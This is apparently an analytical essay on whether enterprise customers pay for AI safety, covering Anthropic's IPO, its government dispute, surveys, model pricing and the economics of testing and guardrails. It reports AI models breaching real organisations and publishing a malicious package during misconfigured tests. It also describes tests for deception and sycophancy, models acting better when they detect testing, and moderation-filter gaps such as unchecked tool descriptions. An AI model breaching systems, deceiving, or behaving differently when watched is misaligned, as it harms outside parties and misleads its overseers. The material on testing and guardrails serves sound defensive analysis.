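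Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97, and attributes the company's growth to demand for Claude, "particularly Claude Code". The share price reflects expected profits from every source. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an analyst who said some buyers may not have wanted to miss out. When trading began, Anthropic's latest published results were for the third quarter.

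### The fight with the Pentagon

A better way to isolate the effect of safety is to look at what customers did after sudden changes in Anthropic's reputation. Three such changes happened in 2026.

In February, Anthropic refused to allow the US government every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that warns the department and its contractors against a supplier. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation,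 and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

An episode like this could make a safety claim believable. In a market for lemons, an honest seller can set itself apart by accepting a loss that a dishonest one would find too large. A refusal that brings a presidential ban causes the seller a loss that everyone can see, unlike a promise in a brochure.

The direct cost was small, however. According to Anthropic's prospectus, government contracts account for under 1% of revenue. At that share, they were worth at most $332 million in the first nine months of 2026. The larger danger was that private customers would follow the government's lead. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

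Some customers would have had good reason. A firm that sells to the Pentagon has to consider which tools it uses in that work. Any firm may also worry about losing access overnight, as happened briefly in June, when an export order led Anthropic to switch off its most powerful models. ITPro reports that the automation company Zapier polled 500 US executives earlier in 2026, and 47% said their enterprise would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. For such a buyer, using a supplier that opposes the government on principle carries the risk that the government will shut that supplier down.

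Revenue grew by 132% in the quarter when the dispute began and by 144% in the next, which rules out a mass departure of customers. But growth that fast can hide a smaller loss. Suppose the dispute drove away customers who would have supplied 5% of second-quarter revenue, or about $600 million. Without that loss, revenue would have grown by 157%, but the loss could not be detected from the published total. The refusal may also have won Anthropic customers who admired it, and those gains would be just as hard to detect.

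### The end of the pause pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what it was building. A new version, built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

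The two positions differ on what a pause achieves. If one lab stops while others continue, it delays its own dangerous model but lets companies that may take less care move ahead. A lab with a long lead can pause and stay ahead, so the new rule keeps the option of pausing for that case. A sceptic would reply that labs hardly ever have a long lead, and that a promise that applies only when it is easy to keep does little for the people it was meant to protect.

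The pledge did almost nothing to protect customers in their role as customers. It was meant to prevent catastrophe, and a large firm would rationally pay very little for that. A pause would also have delayed the next model that the firm wanted to use. If enterprise buyers mainly pay for capability and for protection against their own losses, Anthropic should have lost almost no revenue by dropping the pledge. If they pay for a lab's overall commitment to safety, some of them should have spent less afterward.

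Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. According to Sacra, investors valued the company at $380 billion twelve days before the policy change and at $965 billion in late May. This growth is consistent with customers not caring about the pledge, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which it held firm on safety, began in the same month as the change. A customer who admired Anthropic's refusal in that dispute but disliked its weakening of the pledge might have left its spending unchanged. Quarterly revenue can't separate the two effects, and the new models released that spring would have had a much larger effect than either.

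### The July intrusions

The third event concerns predictable behaviour, which customers do have reason to pay for. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that this happened during evaluations of hacking ability going back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so the models reached real targets. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of downloadable Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. In September, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported a fourth incident.

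Here the timing does seem to suggest a reaction to the disclosure. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and two of the quarter's three months came after the disclosure. Anyone who believes that businesses pay Anthropic for safety could cite the drop as proof.

But Anthropic also cut its prices, which it estimates lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise growth only from 47% to about 52%, so the cuts explain little of the slowdown. Competition may explain more. The Paypers relays a source's account that OpenAI told investors its own growth had accelerated after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model, although OpenAI was raising money at the time and had an incentive to say so. Anthropic also grew at almost exactly 47% in the last quarter of 2025, when there was no such incident, so growth in the spring may have been unusually fast.

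Anthropic's spending on computing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that customers were leaving. Rijo reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of $2 billion in charges for matching donations and $5 billion of computing power under short-term commitments. Anthropic says this short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity bought under multi-year deals. Some of it may have been used to train new models, but a company that had just lost a large share of its customers would have had less need to pay extra for capacity at short notice.

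The closest thing to a direct measure of customers' reaction to the disclosure is the revenue they have contracted for and Anthropic hasn't yet earned. Sacra puts this at $10.8 billion at the end of June and $13.8 billion at the end of September, so customers committed to $3 billion more in those months than Anthropic earned from existing commitments. Some of them will have signed in July, before the disclosure, and a few big contracts could account for much of the increase. Most customers buy without any such commitment. Even so, the firms that could most easily have protested by refusing to sign did not do so in large numbers.

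Sacra also estimates that annualised revenue, which projects the current pace over a full year, rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

Customers may have stayed calm partly because they saw no fault in their own systems, since the intrusions happened in Anthropic's tests and harmed outsiders. Another possible reason is that many couldn't have switched suppliers quickly. The executives in Zapier's poll who depend on one supplier might have been alarmed but unable to switch that month. Continued spending by firms like theirs is weak evidence of what they would pay for a safer model when they next have a choice.

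Customers can move their spending for reasons other than safety, such as a supplier becoming a competitor. Spellbook sells contract-review software to lawyers and built it on other companies' models. Sacra cites a November 2026 Forbes report that Spellbook shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which competes with Spellbook's software.

### Whether the belief is the asset

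If customers react so little to safety news, the reputation may matter elsewhere. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that it matters inside the company. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (June 2026), he proposes that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government.

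He begins with the cynics' view, for which he has some sympathy, that Anthropic's warnings about its models are "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing". A company that calls its new model too dangerous to release is also telling buyers that the model is extremely powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, mainly because of its skill at hacking. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, to the public.

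Thompson tried Fable and found that it made rival models feel "small and dumb", so he can believe that Mythos really was better at finding and exploiting security flaws and that Anthropic had good reason to release it cautiously. The warning could be honest and still help sales. But he thinks the cynics are right to ask why, if the model is so dangerous, Anthropic would release a version of it at all or resist a government that restricts it.

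Thompson's answer starts from the economics of AI labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars on leading models that cheaper, openly available ones then imitate, partly by training on their answers. If models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to whoever supplies the computing power or deals directly with the user. Labs therefore have strong commercial reasons to release their best models quickly and build their own products, as Anthropic did with Claude for Legal. Thompson thinks Anthropic differs from other labs in how it justifies such moves. A company convinced that the world is safer when it is at the frontier can count anything that keeps it there as a contribution to safety.

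This is a more serious charge than hypocrisy, because it applies even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. It is also difficult to refute, because a profitable decision counts as evidence of the licence and a costly one can be explained as an investment in reputation. The pause pledge is the strongest evidence for Thompson's argument. Anthropic gave up a constraint on its own business and explained the change by the need to keep up with less careful rivals, which is the reasoning he describes.

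Anthropic replies that its mission came first and the business serves it. Amodei told Fortune that AI safety "continues to be the highest-level focus". In their letter to prospective shareholders, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", and Boston 25 News notes that the company presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. None of this would satisfy Thompson, because his argument is about the belief these statements express.

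Anthropic has better evidence against the simpler charge of scare-mongering. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the company's prospectus states that concern about catastrophic risks exists "within our organization". Such statements are an unusual way to sell software to a bank. The prospectus was also Anthropic's biggest sales document of the year, yet Zvi complains that it played the danger down. A firm that used fear mainly as advertising would have had less reason to play down the danger, although shareholders and software buyers may respond to different messages.

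A fairer test of the belief is how much Anthropic sacrifices for it. The company gave up its government business, which was under 1% of its revenue. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, but outsiders can't estimate how much the delay cost. As for slowing frontier development across the industry, Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but will take the other steps only if the industry acts together. That is also the profitable course for the developer in Laufer and colleagues' model.

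In the November amendment, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would bring extra safety rules into force, according to Rijo. The same acceleration is central to its business plan. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, Financial Express reports. Zvi thinks the core of the plan is AI that improves itself, and he says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says Anthropic wants investors' money to build ever more autonomous AI while admitting that its safety work might not keep up.

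The founders would be free to slow down, because public shareholders can't outvote them, but the company's contracts would make that harder. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year of September. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, before the share sale, so it could afford to lose some sales for a while. To pay the rest, it needs customers to spend far more than they do now, and so far better models have been the main reason they spend more.

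## What enterprise buyers say and what they pay

Quarterly revenue can't show why any one customer signed, but researchers can ask customers directly. Some kinds of evidence are stronger than others. An executive who agrees that AI safety matters gives up nothing by saying so. One who names an acceptable price reveals a little more, but isn't held to it. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and features, so they have to give up one thing to get another. Actual prices and changes of supplier are the strongest evidence that buyers value something, because they involve real money, but they rarely show what buyers value.

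### Stated willingness to pay

Garg's *Proof Before Premium* reports on 588 interviews that G2, a software review company, held with business professionals about how they budget and pay for AI. Of those who talked about higher prices, 66% would accept only a modest premium, if the seller could justify it. Another 14% would pay more for clearly superior AI, and 14% would refuse any premium.

Efficiency was the main reason to spend money on AI, with 64% citing time saved or smoother workflows. Another 31% wanted a measurable return, such as lower costs, and 5% cited accuracy and quality. Safety doesn't appear as a category. Respondents were free to bring it up, since the interviews were open conversations of up to half an hour, and G2 used AI to sort the transcripts. If many had, safety would probably have its own category. The 31% may include some of safety's benefits, because Garg counts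 reduced risk among the results that can justify a higher price.

The premium in these interviews is mostly the extra that software companies charge for AI features. Buyers who refuse to pay it may not want those features, and agreeing to pay it doesn't express a view on safer and riskier models. The sample also includes people who sell software, and G2's comparison of what buyers and vendors want from pricing covered 151 buyers and 160 vendors.

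In a companion G2 study, more than a quarter of respondents called a 20% premium a dealbreaker, 58% called it a hard sell that clear value could justify, and 12% said they would pay that much or more for something strong or critical to their work.

The companion study also covered accuracy, the closest G2 came to asking about safety. Among respondents who discussed it, 56% said higher accuracy is worth paying materially more for when the stakes are high, 23% would pay only a modest premium, and 20% thought every product should have it anyway. Far fewer, 5%, gave accuracy and quality as a reason to spend on AI, but that was a different question. Most companies buy AI tools to save time and start to care about errors once they depend on the tools.

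One director of sales operations told G2 that a model with a tenth as many errors would be worth at least double the price. The arithmetic in Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, suggests that this could be a bargain. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the task takes 1/p attempts on average, so the cost of finishing it is

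(c + F × (1 − p)) / p

where c is what the buyer pays the developer for one attempt and F is what a failed attempt costs the buyer. Rolfes sets F at $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time. Claude Opus 4.8, at 60 cents an attempt and 90% success, finishes a task for $2.56. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 costs only 13 cents an attempt, but at 75% success it needs $5.83. By the same formula, a model that succeeded 99% of the time could charge about $2.36 an attempt, nearly four times the price of Opus 4.8, before the buyer would have been better off with Opus.

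But Rolfes assumed the success rates, and small changes in them reverse the ranking. At 88% success, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finishes the task for $2.62, slightly more than Opus. At 90%, it would cost about $2.18. The case for paying Anthropic more than Google therefore depends on an assumed gap of two percentage points. It is also a case for paying for reliability, not for safety more broadly.

### Stated concern

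In surveys, more business leaders express concern about AI's risks than about its price. EY, which sells AI consulting, commissioned a survey of 534 senior US business leaders in April and May (EY, 2026). Among those whose organisations invest in AI, 93% said companies need a proper governance framework before employees can safely build their own software with AI, and 82% said their organisation was concerned about the cost of tokens.

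The survey answers do not establish that safety outranks cost, because hardly anyone would tell a pollster that proper governance is unnecessary, and agreeing that it is necessary commits the company to no spending. The answers about cost also show that concern is only loosely tied to behaviour. Among leaders whose companies use tools that consume tokens, 37% said that token use and its cost had made them consider expanding their AI rollout, and only 15% were considering a reduction.

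For *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, hired The Harris Poll to survey 300 senior US executives in May and June 2026. Of these, 91% were concerned that AI agents increase their organisation's financial risk, although a third of the sample was only slightly concerned. Still, 64% believed that the value of agents outweighs the risk. Seventy percent were already using or piloting agents, and only 18% of those said their security staff had formally listed and approved every one. The concern may well be sincere, but it hasn't stopped companies from deploying agents without full approval from their security staff.

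### Reasons for changing models

Buyers are less likely to answer with good intentions when asked about a decision they have already made. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers between 30 June and 10 July 2025. They worked at companies with at least 5,000 employees or at start-ups with at least $5 million in venture funding. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had kept the model they had, and 11% had changed supplier.

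In that survey, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, 61% cited performance as a reason for switching, 36% cited price and 22% cited security and compliance. These percentages may rest on very few people. The 11% who changed supplier are about 17 of the 150 surveyed, so if only they gave reasons, 22% would be about four people.

The figure most favourable to safety sellers comes from the same firm's survey a year earlier. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes its finding that organisations moving to a new model most often cited security and safety (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). Demand for safety may have fallen by half in a year, but the category also changed from "security and safety" to "security and compliance". Both cover a company's fear of leaking customer records, but the 2024 wording is a much better fit for a fear of what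 a chatbot might tell a suicidal customer. We can't tell from the two surveys how much of the 46% came from companies with the second fear.

Drawing on Menlo's later and larger survey, of about 500 US decision-makers, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, up from 24% a year earlier, while OpenAI received 27%. They attributed Anthropic's rise to coding, where they gave it 54% of the market, and did not mention safety as a reason. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and so has a motive to praise it, but it could as easily have praised the company's safety, so the coding explanation is fairly credible.

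Anthropic's lead is less certain. The Decoder reports a survey in which Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI at about 56% of spending on AI models and expected Anthropic to reach about 18% in 2026. The two surveys covered different companies and may have counted different spending, but each ranked first a lab that the investor behind the survey had backed. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, technology chiefs who preferred proprietary models to open ones gave data security as one reason, along with faster improvement and a shortage of in-house talent.

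Traffic data record which models customers use, so they don't depend on what buyers say. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports Vercel's finding that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and that models have a "half-life" of about six weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 led spending in October, its first full month, with just over 14%. Vercel's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch models faster than a bank would.

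Larger companies at least review their AI vendors often. According to Subscription Insider's *Survey*, 77% of 150 senior enterprise decision-makers told Madrona, another venture capital firm, that they do so at least every six months or on a rolling basis. Madrona didn't count how many reviews ended in a switch.

### The missing experiment

No published choice experiment seems to isolate what enterprise buyers would pay for a safer model. The user study in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* comes closest, but it tests whether disclosure changes people's choices, and its participants aren't negotiating a contract for a company.

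To measure what enterprise buyers would pay for safety, a study could recruit people who approve AI contracts and show them pairs of offers, with the option of buying neither. All the products offered would do the buyer's own tasks equally well. The researchers would independently vary the price, the rate of harmful errors, how often hidden instructions hijack the model, what the supplier does with customer data, and the developer's precautions against catastrophe. Otherwise, buyers who only wanted fewer errors could appear to want protection against catastrophe.

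The researchers would then estimate how much each feature adds to an offer's appeal:

V = s × S − m × P

Here S is the improvement in safety, P is the yearly price in thousands of dollars, and s and m are weights that the researchers estimate from the choices. The average buyer's willingness to pay for one unit of safety is s/m. If halving the error rate added 0.4 to an offer's appeal and each extra $1,000 a year took away 0.008, the average buyer would pay 0.4/0.008 = 50 thousand dollars a year for the halving. To give participants a reason to choose truthfully, the researchers could pick one of each participant's choices at random and provide that contract at that price.

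A cheaper approach is to gather the prices of many models and regress them on quality:

log(price) = a + b × capability + c × safety

A positive c would suggest that safer models sell for more, but safety practices vary mostly between developers, and there are only a handful of leading ones. If Anthropic's models were both safer and more expensive, c would also reflect Anthropic's skill at coding, its sales staff and everything else that sets the company apart. Adding more Claude models to the data wouldn't help, because they all come from the same developer.

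Anthropic comes close to selling one model with and without a safeguard, which would be the cleanest comparison. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, at the same price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use it. Ordinary buyers therefore can't choose between the two, but the safer version's list price is no higher. Anthropic also told customers that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor, so one of its selling points is that its safeguards get in the way less.

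### Prices for equal capability

Anthropic's token prices look much like its rivals'. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) puts the cost of one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, at the rates of 10 November, at $8 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $4 with either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology news site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same rates as Sonnet, Meta's Muse Wonder at the same rates as Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the same rates as Fable 5.2. (Google has announced that it will double Carbon's price in December.) At each of these three price levels, a buyer can choose between Anthropic and a developer that makes no comparable claim about safety.

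Models differ in how many tokens they use, so the cost of a finished task is a better basis for comparison. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures this cost when it runs its Intelligence Index. Version 5 of the index, introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Only 5% of the score depends on not making things up, and none of it depends on resisting attacks or refusing dangerous requests. Two models with the same score may therefore differ greatly in safety.

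The table uses scores and costs from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does for each answer. For each model, the right-hand columns give the cheapest model from any other developer that scores at least as high.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cheapest rival at that score or above | Rival's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
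| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 59 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | $6.05 | GPT-6 Astra (max), 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 52 | $3.46 | GPT-6.1 Sol (xhigh), 52 | $0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 54 | $10.02 | GPT-6.1 Sol (max), 55 | $1.27 |
| Grok 4.7 (high) | 35 | $6.18 | GPT-6.1 Sol (low), 35 | $0.16 |
| Mistral Large 4 (high) | 26 | $2.06 | GPT-6.1 Terra (low), 29 | $0.07 |

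At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 costs $8.77 more per task than GPT-6.1 Sol and scores three points higher. A buyer who insists on at least 58 points could get them from Google for $7.76, which is $6.49 more than Sol costs. Capability could therefore account for up to $6.49 of the price gap, or about three-quarters, leaving $2.28 unexplained. One effort setting lower, capability could account for the whole gap, since Opus costs slightly less than the cheapest rival with the same score. Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort costs $8.75 more than Sol, and capability as the index measures it explains none of that difference, because Sol scores a point higher.

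That $8.75 is weak evidence of a trust premium, because if the unexplained part of a price measured trust, buyers would have to trust Grok far more than Claude. xAI's Grok 4.7 costs about 39 times as much as the cheapest model that matches its score, and Mistral's Large 4 about 29 times as much, compared with about 8 times for Claude Sonnet and 1.3 times for Claude Opus at maximum effort. Opus at its lowest effort setting matches Grok's score of 35 for 98 cents a task, less than a sixth of Grok's cost.

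The leftover amounts have many other possible explanations. The index gives a tenth of its weight to research-level physics questions, which few companies care about. Opus 5.5 leads its main coding test and Sonnet 5.5 leads its largest test of office work, so a software firm or a consultancy might reasonably rate both above their overall scores. Buyers may already have written their software around one developer's models, or get discounts that aren't on any price list. A list price is also only the seller's asking price, so a model can be expensive for its score because nobody checks, or because few people buy it at that setting.

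Competition quickly erodes the price of whatever buyers pay for. In July, Rolfes listed Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30. By November, Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10. The lead in capability also changes hands. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the index with a score of 65.

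### A premium or a threshold

Buyers may care about safety without paying more for each improvement. Suppose a bank will reject any AI assistant that hidden instructions hijack more than once in 100 attempts. One supplier's model fails five times in 100 and costs $80,000 a year, another fails once in 100 and costs $100,000, and a third fails once in 1,000 and costs $110,000. The bank buys the $100,000 model. It won't pay another $10,000 for the third because both meet its limit.

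The bank has a threshold. It pays $20,000 more than the cheapest offer because few suppliers pass its test, though an outside observer could easily mistake the extra payment for a trust premium. If the $80,000 supplier fixed its model and kept its price, the bank would switch to it and stop paying extra. A buyer with a true trust premium would keep paying more for the safest model even after every supplier had passed. A threshold still gives a careless developer a strong reason to improve.

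Buyers seem to treat accuracy and security as minimum requirements. One in five of the respondents who discussed accuracy with G2 thought that every product should have it. Yen (2026) surveyed 123 senior executives and managers for *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* and found almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. Yen, who invests in AI start-ups, adds that these buyers want to see a product work on their own data before they commit. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), which covers 306 senior executives in 38 countries, lists security credentials, which a supplier usually either has or lacks, and integration with other software as buyers' main priorities for AI agents. It lists worries about cybersecurity and data as the main barriers to wider use.

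Thresholds also make sense for buyers who can't calculate what an improvement is worth. About 70% of Yen's respondents don't measure AI's impact. A company that doesn't know what its AI errors cost can't tell whether halving them is worth $50,000 or $500, but it can require every supplier to pass the same test.

More than half of the buyers who discussed accuracy with G2 said they would pay materially more for it in high-stakes work. A compliance officer at a life and health insurer expected at least 99% accuracy, because regulators read the company's documents, and also expected to pay extra for it. A buyer with a strict accuracy threshold would say both things if few products met it.

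Data on switching are consistent with buyers applying a threshold to the supplier rather than to each model. In the 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, six times as many companies upgraded models with their existing supplier as switched to another. But customers could equally have stayed because they were satisfied or found it too much trouble to leave. The survey also describes companies that won't use services from Chinese developers, and DeepSeek had only 1% of enterprise use despite an open model and a high-profile launch. However, open models trailed the best closed ones by nine to 12 months, so weaker performance may explain DeepSeek's low share. The best test of a threshold is whether customers leave a supplier that falls below it, and Anthropic had no visible exodus of customers after it disclosed its models' intrusions in July.

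A threshold also matters only if somebody enforces it. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications begins with individual users rather than central purchasing, and that the share may be near 40% when it includes employees who pay with their own cards. In those purchases, nobody is likely to ask the seller for a security certificate. When WitnessAI asked executives where unapproved AI use is most common, 47% named the IT department, more than any other, though IT is often responsible for approving AI tools.

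Companies that do enforce their standards mostly pay for the checking themselves. In the WitnessAI survey, 54% of executives said they spend between 21% and 45% of their AI budget on risk management and governance. The true figure may be lower, because WitnessAI sells products in that category and the executives estimated their own spending. But even a tenth of the AI budget would match the highest premium that many buyers in G2's interviews would consider paying. The money goes to staff, consultants and security software rather than to a lab for a safer model.

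## Selling tools that test and constrain models

Vendors bill for alignment tools separately, so sales of these tools are better evidence of demand for safety than token prices are. Labs know their own models' faults better than anybody else does, but they mostly give their tools away, and other companies earn the revenue.

### Testing before release

A company that wants to offer customers a chatbot usually starts with an evaluation suite, a set of test prompts with a way of scoring the answers. An airline might write 500 questions about refunds and count how many answers match its policy. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, a start-up that automates red-teaming, and said it wanted to find prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools, and agents that stray outside company policy.

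Labs run similar tests for faults that an airline wouldn't think to look for. Anthropic's Petri, launched in October 2025, uses an "auditor" model to simulate a situation and talk to the model under test, and a "judge" model to score the transcript for signs of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or cooperation with harmful requests. The auditor writes its side of the conversation as it goes, so it can follow up on an odd reply, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, the first trials covered 14 leading models and found deception, among other problems.

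A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. For the third version, Anthropic built an add-on that runs the test with the model's real standing instructions and the software it runs in when deployed. An airline has a milder form of the same problem if its test questions look nothing like what passengers type.

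The tests cost little to run. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. It charges for the tokens a test uses, with no extra fee for automatic scoring. For human scoring, it charges 21 cents per task, and the customer supplies the people. Suppose a company tests GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model, on 10,000 chats of 1,000 tokens in and 300 out. A second copy of the model judges each answer, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 200. At the August 2026 prices in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the answers would cost about $62 and the judging about $70. Human scoring would cost $2,100 in fees, plus wages. A seller of test suites therefore can't charge much for running tests and has to earn its money by knowing what to test.

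### How a guardrail handles a chat

Testing can't anticipate everything that customers will type, so many companies also put a guardrail around the model while it is in use. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot to change a booking and includes a passport number. The airline's software combines the message with its own instructions and any relevant documents to form the request.

An input check examines the request before the model sees it. AWS lets customers combine several filters, including ones for content such as hate or violence, denied topics (the airline might rule out medical advice), listed words, and sensitive information. Each filter returns a verdict or a score, which the software compares with a threshold the airline has chosen. The software may then block the request and show a stock apology, mask the passport number and continue, or let everything through.

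If the request passes the input check, the model writes an answer, and an output check examines it, since a harmless question can still produce a harmful reply. Some guardrails also compare the answer with its source documents to catch errors such as an invented refund rule. The software then shows, edits or replaces the answer, and logs the request, the scores and the decision.

A guardrail can block something harmless (a false positive) or let something harmful through (a missed case). Suppose the chatbot handles a million chats, 1,000 of which would each cause $200 of harm. The guardrail catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 900 harmful chats, misses 100 and blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one block in twelve is correct. If every wrongly blocked passenger phones an agent at a cost of $5, the false positives cost about $50,000.

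The guardrail still saves the airline money, because it prevents $180,000 of harm. But if only 100 chats in the million were harmful, it would prevent $18,000 of harm, less than it costs. The break-even point is about 280 harmful chats per million, so a company that doesn't know how often people attack its chatbot can't tell whether the guardrail would save it money.

Lowering a filter's threshold for flagging chats catches more harmful ones but also flags more harmless ones. Adding filters has the same effect. If the input and output filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless chats, and do so independently, at least one of them will flag almost 2% of harmless chats. Companies probably lean towards leniency, because blocked customers complain while a missed case may never be discovered.

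OpenAI's developer documents show how its filter can make errors. A model's polite refusal can set off the filter if it mentions the harmful request, and OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. The filter checks the instructions a model sends to outside tools and the results that come back, but not the tools' descriptions, where an attacker could try to hide text. It doesn't check images for hate speech, so an image sent without text scores zero in that category. Sometimes the check fails and returns an error, and the developer has to decide in advance whether to show the answer anyway.

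Even text is hard to classify. In its notes on the moderation model, OpenAI reports that an earlier version scored 0.417 on hateful content, and that 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the score to 0.551. A score of 1 requires a threshold that catches every case without a false alarm.

The remaining drawback is delay. Chatbots normally show their answers word by word, but OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only when the full answer is ready. If a model writes 60 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes five seconds. The airline can make passengers wait for the full answer or show them unchecked text as the model writes it.

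### Watching and looking inside

Software, or a person reading a sample of transcripts, monitors the log for changes such as a rise in blocked requests, a new kind of attack, or more wrong answers after the developer updates the model. OpenAI updates its moderation model continually and warns that developers who set their own thresholds may have to reset them. The logs also help a company answer to its auditors, and OpenAI promised business customers that Promptfoo's technology would help them document their tests and meet compliance demands.

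Interpretability tools examine the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to a concept, such as deception or a particular chemical, and can sometimes strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the answer changes. In principle, this could reveal a fault that does not show in the model's answers, which no filter on inputs and outputs can do.

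Interpretability tools are the hardest of these to sell to an ordinary company. An airline that uses Claude or a GPT model over the internet receives text but not the model's internal numbers, which these tools analyze. An interpretability company can work with the lab that built the model, or with customers that run open models, whose files anyone can download. That leaves out most of the firms in the earlier surveys, which spend mainly on closed models.

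### The bill for a million chats

Suppose a company screens one million customer-service chats, each with 1,000 tokens in and 300 out. AWS charges for guardrails by the text unit of up to 1,000 characters, rounding up. ManageEngine gives the usual rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English, so each chat has about 4,000 characters in and 1,200 out. That makes six units per chat, four for the input and two for the output, or six million units for all the chats. AWS's content filter costs 15 cents per 1,000 units, so the bill is $900.

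The table compares this with the cost of the model calls, using August 2026 Bedrock prices for OpenAI's models in the eastern US and the standard price for Claude Sonnet 5. The last column adds the denied-topics filter (another $900) and the sensitive-information filter ($600), for a total of $2,400.

| Model | Cost of one million chats | Content filter ($900) as a share | Three filters ($2,400) as a share |
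|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $616 | 146% | 390% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $6,160 | 15% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $7,500 | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $15,400 | 6% | 16% |

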